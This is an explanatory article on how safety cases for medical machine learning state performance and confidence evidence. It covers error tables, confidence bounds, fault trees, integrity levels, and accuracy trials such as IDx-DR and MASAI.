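# Performance and confidence evidence in safety cases for machine learning in medicine and other high-stakes uses

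## What a safety case is and what its numbers claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, and a regulator, hospital or other party with the power to refuse approval checks it for flaws. Nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have worked under safety cases for decades. Hospitals now face the question of whether machine learning, which is software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, is acceptably safe. Such software gets some share of its inputs wrong however carefully its developers work, so the argument for its safety relies heavily on numbers.

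### The argument and its parts

Suppose a system screens photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, for damage from diabetes. A clinic photographs each patient once a year. If the software flags the photograph, the patient sees an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient goes home until next year. The top claim of the system's safety case might be, "The system is acceptably safe for annual screening of adults with diabetes in this region's clinics, with this model of camera."

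Nobody can test that sentence directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims that evidence can support. These are that the system misses few enough patients with sight-threatening disease, that it raises few enough false alarms for the specialists to cope with, that it passes unreadable photographs to a human, and that clinic staff act on its output as the developer intended. A test on photographs that specialists have already diagnosed supports the sub-claim about missed disease, and a trial in working clinics supports the one about staff. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the specialists' diagnoses were right, that the clinics will keep the same camera, and that the developer has not overlooked some other way the system could hurt a patient. If an assumption fails, the claims that depend on it lose their support, even though the test results are unchanged.

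Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses Goal Structuring Notation, a standard graphical format in which claims appear as goals and evidence as solutions, with separate symbols for context, assumptions and the strategy for breaking one goal into several. Another common scheme has only claims, arguments and evidence. For this scheme, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the argument, which a folder of test reports lacks, as the rule that connects what is known to what the developer wants to conclude.

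*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents an assurance case for a published system from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. A safety case is an assurance case whose claims concern safety. The system reads three-dimensional scans of the retina. One neural network maps the tissues, and another uses the map to choose one of four referral suggestions. From the scans alone, the system matched the two best of eight human experts and outperformed the other six. When the experts could also consult photographs and clinical notes, the system matched the best five and outperformed the other three.

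Setting these results out as an argument showed what they had not established. All the data came from Moorfields, so Picardi and Habli limited the claims to that hospital. They had no evidence that clinicians would find the tissue map useful, and marked that claim as undeveloped. They also could not say whether matching human experts is good enough, because neither regulators nor doctors had agreed on a criterion.

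### Where safety cases came from and who requires them

Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965 required nuclear plants to obtain a licence, and a standard licence condition demands an adequate safety case, as Wilkinson recounts in *Safety Cases* (2002). Accidents then led other industries to adopt the idea. In 1974, an explosion at the Flixborough chemical works killed 28 people after a poorly executed modification to the plant. The 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy led to a European directive, under which Britain required chemical manufacturers to write safety reports from 1984. The destruction of the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988 killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation.

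Under all these regimes, the operator writes the case, on the principle that whoever creates a risk must control it, and an independent regulator can stop the activity if the case is poor. The operator must show that it has reduced risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", so it may take cost into account but must spend more to reduce greater risks. It must also set performance standards for the parts on which safety depends. Wilkinson cautions that inspectors have found well-run installations with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made them look better than they were.

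The THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* reports that healthcare adopted safety cases late, and mostly for medical devices and information systems. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has one standard for manufacturers of health IT, DCB0129, and another for the organisations that deploy it, DCB0160. DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk throughout development, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documentation, including a clinical safety case report. NHS England advises that a company must still do this work even if it has already followed ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices.

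Health bodies currently have a legal duty only to "have regard to" the two standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England's guide for developers, *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*, nevertheless describes compliance as legally required. Newer legislation allows a "must comply" duty that can also cover IT suppliers, and future revisions will probably use it. The review also acknowledges that the current versions, from 2018, do not deal adequately with artificial intelligence. All eleven focus groups that NHS England convened in 2025 identified gaps of this kind, and a public consultation on revising the standards closed in September 2026.

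### Why machine learning strains the method

A classical safety case relies on a specification. Engineers write down what the system must do, work through how each part could fail, and check the finished product against the specification. Lee and colleagues stress that this approach depends heavily on predictability, meaning that the same input gives the same output and people understand how the components behave.

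No one can write that specification for the retinal system. An eye specialist can recognise a small haemorrhage but cannot state the rule, in pixel values, that distinguishes it from a speck of dust on the lens. So the developer collects thousands of photographs labelled with the right answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts a mathematical function until its outputs mostly agree with those answers. As Paterson and colleagues put it, the data set takes the place of the specification. A gap in the data then becomes a gap in the specification, possibly one that nobody chose or noticed. If the training photographs contain very few cases of a rare condition, the system may never have learned it, and a high overall score will not reveal this. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns about this case.

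Errors also mean something different for a learned system. A wrong output from conventional software is usually a bug, and the safety case can require a fix. A learned function only approximates the right answer, so the developer of the retinal system expects some misses, and retraining to correct one may cause others. The safety case therefore has to claim that the system is wrong rarely enough, rather than that it does what its specification requires. The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm each error does, which requires a separate calculation.

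Safety cases are even harder to make for general-purpose AI. Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of these models' abilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may update a model after the assessment without telling the organisation that uses it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-developed response for ordinary machine learning is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. The development team works through six stages, each producing one part of the safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate it with a car that must recognise stop signs using a video camera. One of their measures, mean average precision, is a combined score for how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it places them.

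| Stage | What the team has to settle | Numbers in the stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety assurance scoping | What the component must do for the whole vehicle to be safe, and where | Correct detection in 95% of frames when a sign is within 80 metres; under 1% false detections per frame |
| 2. Requirements | How those needs translate into scores for a model | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across set ranges of rain, fog and glare |
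| 3. Data management | Which data to gather for training and testing | Equal numbers of samples for each road sign |
| 4. Model learning | Which candidate model to choose | Missed signs against false detections, on internal test data |
| 5. Model verification | Whether the model meets its requirements on data kept apart from development | Scores on independent data; the density of fog at which the score drops below 0.90 |
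| 6. Deployment | Whether the result survives on the real hardware and in use | Repeat tests on the car's own computer; monitoring |

Every stage involves numbers. The numbers in stages 1 and 2 are requirements, and those in stages 4 to 6 are results to check against those requirements.

The team derives the 95% in stage 1 in several steps. It first asks how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. It then divides that figure by the number of signs on a typical 1,000 miles to get the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many successive frames, so the car can miss it in some of them and still detect it. The retinal clinic gets only one verdict per visit, so it would be a mistake to apply the 95% there.

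For Stage 5, Paterson and colleagues advise testers to gather difficult cases on purpose, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on a deliberately hard test is not the rate to expect on the road. A safety case that needs the expected road error rate has to get it from a different sample.

Performance scores can miss some hazards entirely. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed: the system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the tissue. A count of right and wrong classifications would treat that case as a success. Paterson and colleagues accept that how to define precise safety metrics is still an open question.

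### The error table

Suppose the developer of the retinal system tests it on 1,000 patients, of whom 60 have sight-threatening disease. Every result falls into one of four cells.

| | Disease present (60 patients) | Disease absent (940 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the patient | 57 true positives | 57 false positives |
| System clears the patient | 3 false negatives | 883 true negatives |

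Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, here 57 out of 60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears, here 883 out of 940, or 93.9%. A developer can usually increase one at the other's expense by moving the threshold at which the system flags someone.

The failure rate is the probability that the system makes a safety-relevant error on one use. Someone has to decide which errors are safety-relevant. If only missed disease counts, the failure rate estimated from the test is 3 in 1,000 patients screened. If needless referrals count too, it is 60 in 1,000. The same three misses are 5% of the patients who had the disease, so readers need to know which group a percentage refers to.

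### Why "94% accurate" is a third of a claim

The system in the table gave the right answer for 57 + 883 = 940 of 1,000 patients, so its maker can truthfully advertise it as 94% accurate. A program that cleared every patient without analyzing the photograph would also be 94% accurate, but it would miss all 60 people with disease. Accuracy combines two kinds of error with very different consequences into a single rate, so it is better for a safety case to report sensitivity and specificity separately.

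Even a well-chosen rate describes only the results of one test. The 95% sensitivity comes from 60 patients, and another 60 might have produced one miss or seven instead of three. A confidence bound accounts for this variation by giving an upper or lower limit on the unknown true rate, at a stated confidence level. For 57 hits out of 60, the lower bound at 95% confidence is about 87.6%. If the developer had tested 600 patients with disease and found 570, the advertised sensitivity would still be 95%, but the lower bound would rise to about 93%.

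The remaining part is the setting, which engineers describe by an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs the system will receive in real use. It covers how many patients have disease, how severe it is, how old the patients are and how good the photographs are. The chance that the system misses disease in a given patient is the share of patients with disease times the share of those patients whose disease it misses. If the system moves from a clinic where 6% of patients have sight-threatening disease to one where 12% do, and we generously assume that sensitivity and specificity do not change, that chance doubles from 0.06 × 0.05, or 3 in 1,000, to 0.12 × 0.05, or 6 in 1,000, while the headline accuracy stays at 94%.

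A numerical claim in a safety case therefore needs a rate, a confidence level and a setting. For the retinal system, the claim could be that, with 95% confidence, the software flags at least 87.6% of patients with sight-threatening disease among adults with diabetes who attend these clinics and are photographed with this camera. This is far more useful to a regulator than "94% accurate".

Published figures often fall short of this form. The stop-sign requirement has a rate (95% of frames) and a setting (signs within 80 metres) but no confidence level, so it does not settle how much testing would show that a detector meets it. The Moorfields case reports 99.21% and 99.93% for urgent referrals on two makes of scanner. These figures are areas under a curve, not accuracies. Each is the probability that a scan in need of urgent referral gets a higher score than one that is not. An error rate can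 be calculated only once someone sets a threshold. The case gives no confidence bound for either figure, and the higher one comes from 116 test scans, compared with 997 for the other.

### Two things called confidence

Many models attach a number, called a confidence score, to each output. The retinal software might flag a photograph and display a confidence of 0.98, which applies to that one photograph. The software computes the score with the same learned function that produces the verdict, and it can give a wrong verdict a score of 0.98.

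The 95% in the claim above comes from the test. If the true sensitivity were only 87.6%, the software would still detect disease in 57 or more of 60 patients who have it about one time in twenty. A developer could strengthen the claim only by testing more patients or getting better results, not by making the software produce higher scores. Confidence scores can still be useful in a safety case, for instance to decide which photographs to send to a human grader, but the developer then has to show that low scores pick out the likely errors.

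Confidence in a claim also depends on more than the statistical confidence level. The 95% accounts only for chance in the selection of the 60 patients. If the specialists who supplied the diagnoses had overlooked early disease, or if the test photographs were sharper than those the clinics take, the calculation would still give 87.6%, but a reader who knew this would have good reason to trust the claim less.

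## From tolerable harm to a required error rate

The retinal system's test supports a sensitivity of at least 87.6%, but a regulator cannot tell from the test whether 87.6% is enough. That depends on what happens to the patients the system misses and how many missed patients the health service will accept. The required sensitivity therefore has to come from an analysis of harm, ideally one that the developer finishes before running the test.

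### Tracing an error to an injury

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe a procedure for this and try it on a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and cables. They begin with what the people affected want to avoid. A wind farm owner worries about its cables, the inspection company also worries about its robot, and a regulator worries about the environment. The team turns these concerns into safety properties, such as the robot always keeping a minimum distance from equipment it has recognised.

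The team then does a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a structured brainstorming method from the chemical industry. Experts apply guide words, such as "too late", "wrong value" and "no value", to each flow of information in the system. When they applied "wrong value" to the flow from the robot's object detector to its route planner, they identified a misclassified object as the cause and listed erratic navigation and collision among the consequences. Possible remedies included acoustic guidance and a rule that the robot stays as far away as it can when the detector is uncertain. A remedy can introduce new safety properties, so the team may have to repeat the study.

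In the retinal clinic, "no value" might mean that the software returns no result and nobody notices, and "wrong value" might mean that it clears a patient who has disease. Suppose a human grader also checks every photograph the software clears. A wrong value then leads to injury in five steps: the software clears a diseased patient, the grader agrees, the patient goes home for a year, the disease advances, and the patient loses some sight.

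Dong and colleagues join such chains into a fault tree, a diagram with the harm at the top and the failures of individual components at the bottom. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. The event above an OR gate happens if any of the events below it happens, so for rare events the probabilities roughly add up. In the clinic, an AND gate combines the software's miss with the grader's miss. An OR gate then combines the result with other causes of harm, such as a letter sent to the wrong address.

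Engineers can work up the tree from known component failure rates to the rate of harm, or down from a tolerable rate of harm to a limit for each component. Several sets of limits will usually meet the same tolerable rate, so Dong and colleagues recommend trying different ones to find the most practical. The limit for the machine learning component becomes its required error rate. If retraining cannot achieve that rate, the team has to improve something else in the tree.

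### A worked example

Suppose the health service tolerates at most 1 serious missed case per 100,000 patients screened, where a serious missed case is sight-threatening disease that both the software and the grader miss. In this population, 1% of patients have sight-threatening disease, and the grader misses 10% of the cases that the software misses.

Of 100,000 patients, 1,000 have the disease. The requirement is

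1,000 × (software's miss rate) × 0.10 ≤ 1,

so the software may miss at most 1% of cases, and its sensitivity must be at least 99%. The 95% that the system scored in its test would lead to 5 serious missed cases per 100,000 patients. At the lower bound of 87.6%, there would be about 12.

This limit applies only to this population. If 6% of patients had the disease, the software could miss no more than about 0.17% of those cases. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance to one branch of the tree. If the health service reserves half of it for lost letters and other failures, the software's limit falls from 1% to 0.5%.

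The 10% is the least certain number in the calculation. It has to be the share of *the software's misses* that the grader also misses. This can be much higher than the share of all diseased photographs that the grader misses, because early disease and blurred photographs are hard for both. If the grader misses half of what the software misses, the software's limit drops to 0.2%.

| Share of the software's misses that the grader also misses | Share of cases the software may miss | Required sensitivity |
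|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The 10% is doubtful for other reasons too. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote template safety arguments for autonomous systems for Britain's defence laboratory, list the danger that a machine's decision skews the judgement of the person reviewing it. The grader's task is also monotonous. If the software misses 1% of cases and has the 93.9% specificity measured in its test, only about one in 9,300 of the photographs it clears shows disease. Someone who looks at thousands of healthy retinas in a row seems unlikely to reliably catch nine out of ten of the diseased ones.

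Aviation has a strict rule for such cases. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of airliner systems, treats failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A health service that followed this rule would give the grader no credit without evidence of independence, and would use the last row of the table.

The FAA also works through a fault tree in which a hidden fault, present on 4 flights in 1,000, combines with a second fault to cause a catastrophe. The chance of both on one flight is 1 in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because the probability of a hidden fault of this kind must not exceed 1 in 1,000. Without that limit, too many aircraft would fly in a state where one more fault would cause a catastrophe. A grader who has stopped paying attention is a similar hidden fault, since nobody notices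 until the software misses something.

### Who decides what is tolerable

The allowance of 1 in 100,000 used above is an assumption. Dong and colleagues say that existing safety standards cannot be applied to systems that learn, and that there is no commonly accepted practice for certifying such systems. Assessors therefore borrow principles from older industries, and different principles can give very different allowances.

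The British rule that risk must be as low as reasonably practicable does not by itself set an error rate. Bloomfield and colleagues pair it with a separate limit on tolerable risk, so a developer who has met the limit must still make any improvement worth its cost. If the retinal software misses 1% of cases and a second neural network would cheaply reduce that to 0.5%, the developer should add the network. To make this argument, the developer must know how much each improvement would reduce the risk, which is often unclear for machine learning.

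French railway law instead requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. This gives a numerical requirement if somebody has measured the existing system's safety. The US Food and Drug Administration applies a similar principle, substantial equivalence, to many new medical devices, whose makers must show that they are equivalent to a device already on the market. Both principles are weak when the old system was not very safe. Performance can also decline over successive devices. If each new device may be one percentage point less sensitive than the one before, the fifth new device could be five points less sensitive than the original.

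Dong and colleagues also mention minimum endogenous mortality, which requires that a new system not noticeably increase the risk of death for the age group with the lowest natural death rate. This criterion suits railways and power stations better than a screening test, where the main danger is that an existing disease goes untreated.

Public opinion also affects how much harm is tolerable. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one. They also raise the possibility of accepting a temporary increase in risk for a longer-term benefit. Accepting such an increase in a clinic would need a very good justification.

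### The trouble with "as good as a doctor"

Machine learning in medicine is usually compared with clinicians. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues link this habit to the difficulty of defining concrete safety requirements, which leaves human performance as the "gold standard". Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising basis for targets in many fields, but they could not set a figure for their own robot because they lacked data on how often human divers and remote operators fail. Even for self-driving cars, where far more data exist, the targets they cite range from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer.

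Clinicians also differ from one another. At Moorfields, two of the eight experts matched the retinal system from scans alone, and five did when they also had photographs and notes. A claim that a system is "as good as an expert" could therefore be true or false depending on which expert the developer chose and what that expert saw. The same clinician may also judge the same scan differently on different occasions, so even a comparison with one clinician needs repeated readings.

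These differences greatly affect the required error rate. Suppose the sensitivity of human graders ranges from 90% to 98%. Software may then miss 10% of cases if it has to match the weakest grader, but only 2% if it has to match the best. Both limits are looser than the 1% in the worked example, so a system could match the best grader and still miss more cases than the health service allows.

Software and humans with equal sensitivity may also miss different cases. A human check will catch nearly all of the software's misses if any human would spot them, but none if they are exactly the cases that humans miss. A study therefore has to record which cases the software and the humans each missed, as well as their sensitivities. Human performance is a useful minimum, since few patients would want a system worse than their present care, but it is a poor substitute for working out how much harm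 the errors would cause.

### Integrity levels and one in a billion

Other industries have standard bands for required failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels, with separate targets for systems that act rarely and those that act often or continuously. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws the line at one demand per year. Low-demand systems, such as emergency shutdown valves, have a target probability of failure each time they have to act, while the others have a target rate of dangerous failures per hour.

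| Safety integrity level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure per demand | Factor by which this reduces risk | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
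| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

Engineers choose a safety integrity level by comparing the risk without the safety function to the tolerable risk. In the worked example, all 1,000 diseased patients would be missed without screening, and the health service tolerates 1 missed patient, so screening must reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. Software that misses 1% of cases contributes a factor of 100, and a grader who misses 10% of the cases the software missed contributes a factor of 10. If the grader contributes only a factor of 2, the software has to contribute a factor of 500. In HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, a factor of ten or less is too small for even level 1.

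The software screens diseased patients far more often than once a year, so the hourly column applies, rather than the column in which a 1% miss rate falls on the border between levels 1 and 2. At that miss rate, a service that screens 20 patients an hour would miss a diseased patient about once every 500 hours, which is 200 times too often for level 1. A screening programme should state its target per patient, since the hourly bands were designed for machinery. The standard also has requirements for how developers build the system, so a low failure rate alone is not enough to meet a level.

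In aviation, the FAA sets the allowed rate of a failure by the severity of its outcome. A "major" failure condition, which might injure passengers, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "hazardous" one, which might kill a small number of people, is allowed about once in 10 million. A "catastrophic" one, which would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, is allowed about once in a billion.

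The last figure depends on an assumed number of failure conditions. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the starting objective is less than one accident per 10 million hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. Dividing this among 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident gives one per billion hours for each. According to Sassofia (2024), an aviation training company, regulators chose the number 100 arbitrarily because nobody could check the total rate until every system on the aircraft had been analysed.

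One in a billion is also a limit for the whole chain of events, not for each component. On a one-hour flight, two independent units would meet the limit if a catastrophe required both to fail and each had a failure probability of about 1 in 32,000. The FAA does not accept meeting the limit as sufficient. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and the FAA gives little weight to a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure does happen. Hospitals could usefully copy these two rules even where a one-in-a-billion limit would be absurd or impossible to demonstrate by testing.

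### What a positive result is worth

The clinic needs to consider false alarms as well as the required miss rate, because software can achieve perfect sensitivity by flagging everybody. The burden of false alarms depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease.

Take a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and give it to 1,000 patients of whom 1% have the disease. It flags 9 of the 10 patients with disease and 99 of the 990 without. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are right, or about 8%. This share is called the positive predictive value. If 20% of the patients have the disease, the same test flags 180 of the 200 with disease and 80 of the 800 without, so about 69% of positive results are right. With prevalence *p*, the general formula is

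positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The test is 90% accurate in both groups, but the chance that a given result is correct depends on how common the disease is. At 1% prevalence, eleven out of twelve alarms are false, and staff who learn this from experience may stop taking the alarms seriously. At 20%, alarms are more often correct, but 1 in 37 patients whom the test clears has the disease, compared with 1 in 892 at 1%. A developer who tests a system on hospital patients and sells it for screening healthy adults therefore has to recalculate these figures, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

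### What the area under the curve leaves out

Developers often summarise a model by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of diseased patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it, the measure used in the Moorfields figures, is the chance that a diseased patient scores higher than a healthy one. But a clinic uses one threshold, and two models with the same area can perform very differently at that threshold.

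Suppose Model A gives 80% of diseased patients higher scores than any healthy patient, but scores the other 20% as if they were healthy. Model B gives 80% of healthy patients lower scores than any diseased patient, but scores the other 20% as if they were diseased. Both have an area under the ROC curve of 0.90. To reach the 99% sensitivity that the worked example requires, Model A has to flag 95% of healthy patients, which makes it useless for screening, while Model B has to flag about 20%. If 80% sensitivity were enough, Model A would be the better choice, because it could reach that with no false alarms.

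Even a very high area under the curve can allow very different false-alarm rates. The Moorfields system's area for urgent referrals was 99.21%. At 99% sensitivity, that area would mean false alarms for 1.6% of the other patients if the curve were shaped like Model B's, but 37% if it were shaped like Model A's. The area also stays the same when prevalence changes, so it can't be used to predict what share of alarms will be right. The area is a reasonable way to compare candidate models early in development, but the safety case needs the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold that the clinic will use.

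### Weighting errors by severity

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that only misclassifications of a certain type may lead to a hazard. In an example from Dong and colleagues, mistaking a red traffic light for green may cause a crash, while mistaking green for red only holds up traffic.

Suppose that, over 100,000 patients, one model makes 300 needless referrals and misses 10 patients with disease. Another makes 100 needless referrals and misses 50 patients. The second model is more accurate, with fewer than half as many errors. But the first is safer if a missed case does more than five times as much harm as a needless referral, which is almost certainly true for sight-threatening disease.

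Sensitivity has the same defect on a smaller scale. The three patients the retinal system missed in its test might have had early disease that could wait until the next annual photograph, or they might have been the three most urgent of the 60 cases. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues (2020) therefore argue in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* that the central claim should be that the model meets its specific safety requirements, not that it performs well in general. In one of their examples, a car's developers know that pedestrians pushing bicycles have caused failures before. The requirements must then mention these pedestrians, because they are too rare to affect an average score.

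One option is to give each type of error a weight and limit the weighted total. This forces the developer to state how bad each error is, but it allows a trade that patients might not accept. If a missed case counts as much as 50 needless referrals, the system could miss one more patient and keep the same total by avoiding 50 needless referrals. Separate limits for each level of severity, as in aviation, prevent this trade. The retinal system would have a very strict limit for missed disease that can blind within weeks, a looser one for disease that can safely wait a year, and a limit on needless referrals based on how many appointments the specialists have.

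## Clinical studies and what medical regulators ask for

Once an analysis of harm has produced a required sensitivity, such as the 99% in the worked example, the next step is to test whether the software reaches it. In medicine, this usually means an accuracy study, in which the software examines a group of patients, experts separately establish which of them have the disease, and a statistician counts the errors. The reliability of that count depends mostly on decisions the investigators make before they see any results.

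### How an accuracy study works

The developer first freezes the software. If engineers can still adjust it while results come in, they will tend to fix the errors this study happens to reveal, and the final score will be too high. The study must also exclude anyone whose photographs were used in training.

The investigators then need a reference standard, the best available method of establishing who has the disease. For the retinal system, this might be a panel of specialists examining better photographs than the clinic takes. The specialists must not know the software's results, because they are more likely to call a doubtful case diseased if the software has flagged it.

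Finally, the investigators set a performance goal, a threshold that the confidence bound of the result must clear. Suppose the goal is a sensitivity of 85%, and the software detects 180 of 200 patients with disease, or 90%. One common way to calculate which true sensitivities are compatible with this result is the Wilson interval. For an observed share *p* among *n* patients, its two ends are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

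where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval here is about 85.1% to 93.4%, so the software passes. If it had detected 179 patients, the lower end would have been 84.5%, and it would have failed. Software that truly detects 90% of cases therefore has little better than an even chance of passing this study, and a prudent developer would recruit more patients.

For 57 detections among 60 patients, the one-sided 95% lower bound given earlier is 87.6%. The lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is stricter, at about 86%. A study report should state which it uses, since the difference can decide whether a system passes.

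Sensitivity is harder to estimate precisely in subgroups. If 20 of the 200 patients have dark irises and the software detects 18 of them, its sensitivity in this subgroup is again 90%, but the interval runs from about 70% to 97%, so the software might miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of these patients. A study of this size also cannot meet a goal of 99%, because even if the software detected all 200 patients, the lower end of the interval would be only 98.1%.

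### The IDx-DR trial

The historical model for such studies is the trial of IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease from photographs. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in any field of medicine. "Autonomous" means that no clinician has to interpret the image as well. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease at ten US primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018).

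The company that makes IDx-DR paid for the trial, and its founder led it, so the safeguards against tampering are important. An outside firm locked the software before the trial began, held the results in escrow and kept the company away from both. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Certified photographers then took stereoscopic pictures of the same patients, covering more than twice as much of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded these by majority vote without seeing the software's output.

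Partway through the study, the investigators began recruiting people with high blood sugar, because they needed more participants with disease to measure sensitivity. About half of the participants with disease came from this group. Recruiting sicker people can distort the results, so the analysis plan included a correction for specificity.

| | Goal for the lower bound | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
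| Sensitivity | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

These results come from a statistical model. The raw counts were 173 detections among 198 participants with disease and 556 correct negative results among 621 without it.

The abstract gives different goals, 85% and 82.5%, and reports that the system exceeded them. In the statistical plan, however, these were the values the investigators hoped for when they chose the sample size, and the trial had to rule out 75% and 77.5%. The lower bound for sensitivity was 81.8%, which is above 75% but below 85%. A safety case could therefore cite the trial as evidence that sensitivity is at least 81.8% in such clinics, but not that it is at least 85%.

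Forty participants had no completed expert grading, which could have affected the results. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated them as if the experts had contradicted the software on all forty. Sensitivity dropped to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which still narrowly cleared the goal.

Another 33 participants had an expert grading, but the software rejected their photographs as too poor to use. The main analysis left out these participants, ten of whom had disease. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity is 173 out of 208, or 83%. If the clinic refers everyone with unreadable photographs to a specialist, sensitivity is 183 out of 208, or 88%, but 23 more people are referred needlessly. The safety case should therefore state both the sensitivity and what the clinic does with unreadable photographs.

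An almost identical version of the system had scored 97% on a laboratory dataset, ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues give likely reasons for the gap. In the laboratory, the experts had judged the same images as the software, so they could not see disease outside the frame. The trial also had less skilled photographers and did not select its patients as favourably. A developer with only a laboratory score should expect a similar drop in the clinic.

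The system did better on sight-threatening disease, detecting 37 of the 38 participants whose photographs showed it. With so few cases, the confidence interval is wide, from 86.2% to 99.9%. Measured performance also depended on the reference standard. A separate scan of retinal thickness found swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 participants. Experts had identified only 6 of them from photographs, while the system flagged 16.

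Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but the study could have missed a serious difference. Black participants made up 28% of the sample, so if disease was equally common in every group, about 56 of them had it. A confidence interval for sensitivity based on 56 people is roughly 17 percentage points wide.

Other developers have kept to this design. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a competing system in over 1,200 patients. The successor to IDx-DR works with a cheaper handheld camera, and its developers ran a new study of it at eight US practices in 2023. They describe the study as preregistered in *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, but they registered it 26 days after enrolment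 began.

### Testing the software together with its users

IDx-DR works alone, so its own sensitivity is close to the sensitivity patients get in practice. Most medical software instead advises a clinician, and its own score can be a poor guide to how well the two perform together. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 85 of 100 cancers. The software marks 90 of the 100, including 10 of the 15 that the radiologist misses. If the radiologist accepts those 10 marks and keeps all 85 findings, the two together find 95. If the radiologist dismisses the 10 marks and drops the 5 findings that the software did not mark, they find only 80.

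A reader study measures which of these happens by having several clinicians interpret the same cases with and without the software and comparing the results. Reader studies usually provide the main evidence for software that helps clinicians interpret images. They are much cheaper than trials, but the readers know they are being tested, the case sets often contain far more disease than clinicians see in a normal working day, and no patient's care depends on the answers. A radiologist may be more alert in a reader study than after reading 80 normal mammograms on a Friday afternoon.

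A randomised trial avoids these problems by changing the care of real patients. The largest such trial of medical AI is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its main results, from 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is the normal practice. In the other group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it.

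The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that the screening missed, so their rate comes closer to measuring harm than a comparison with an expert panel does. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18).

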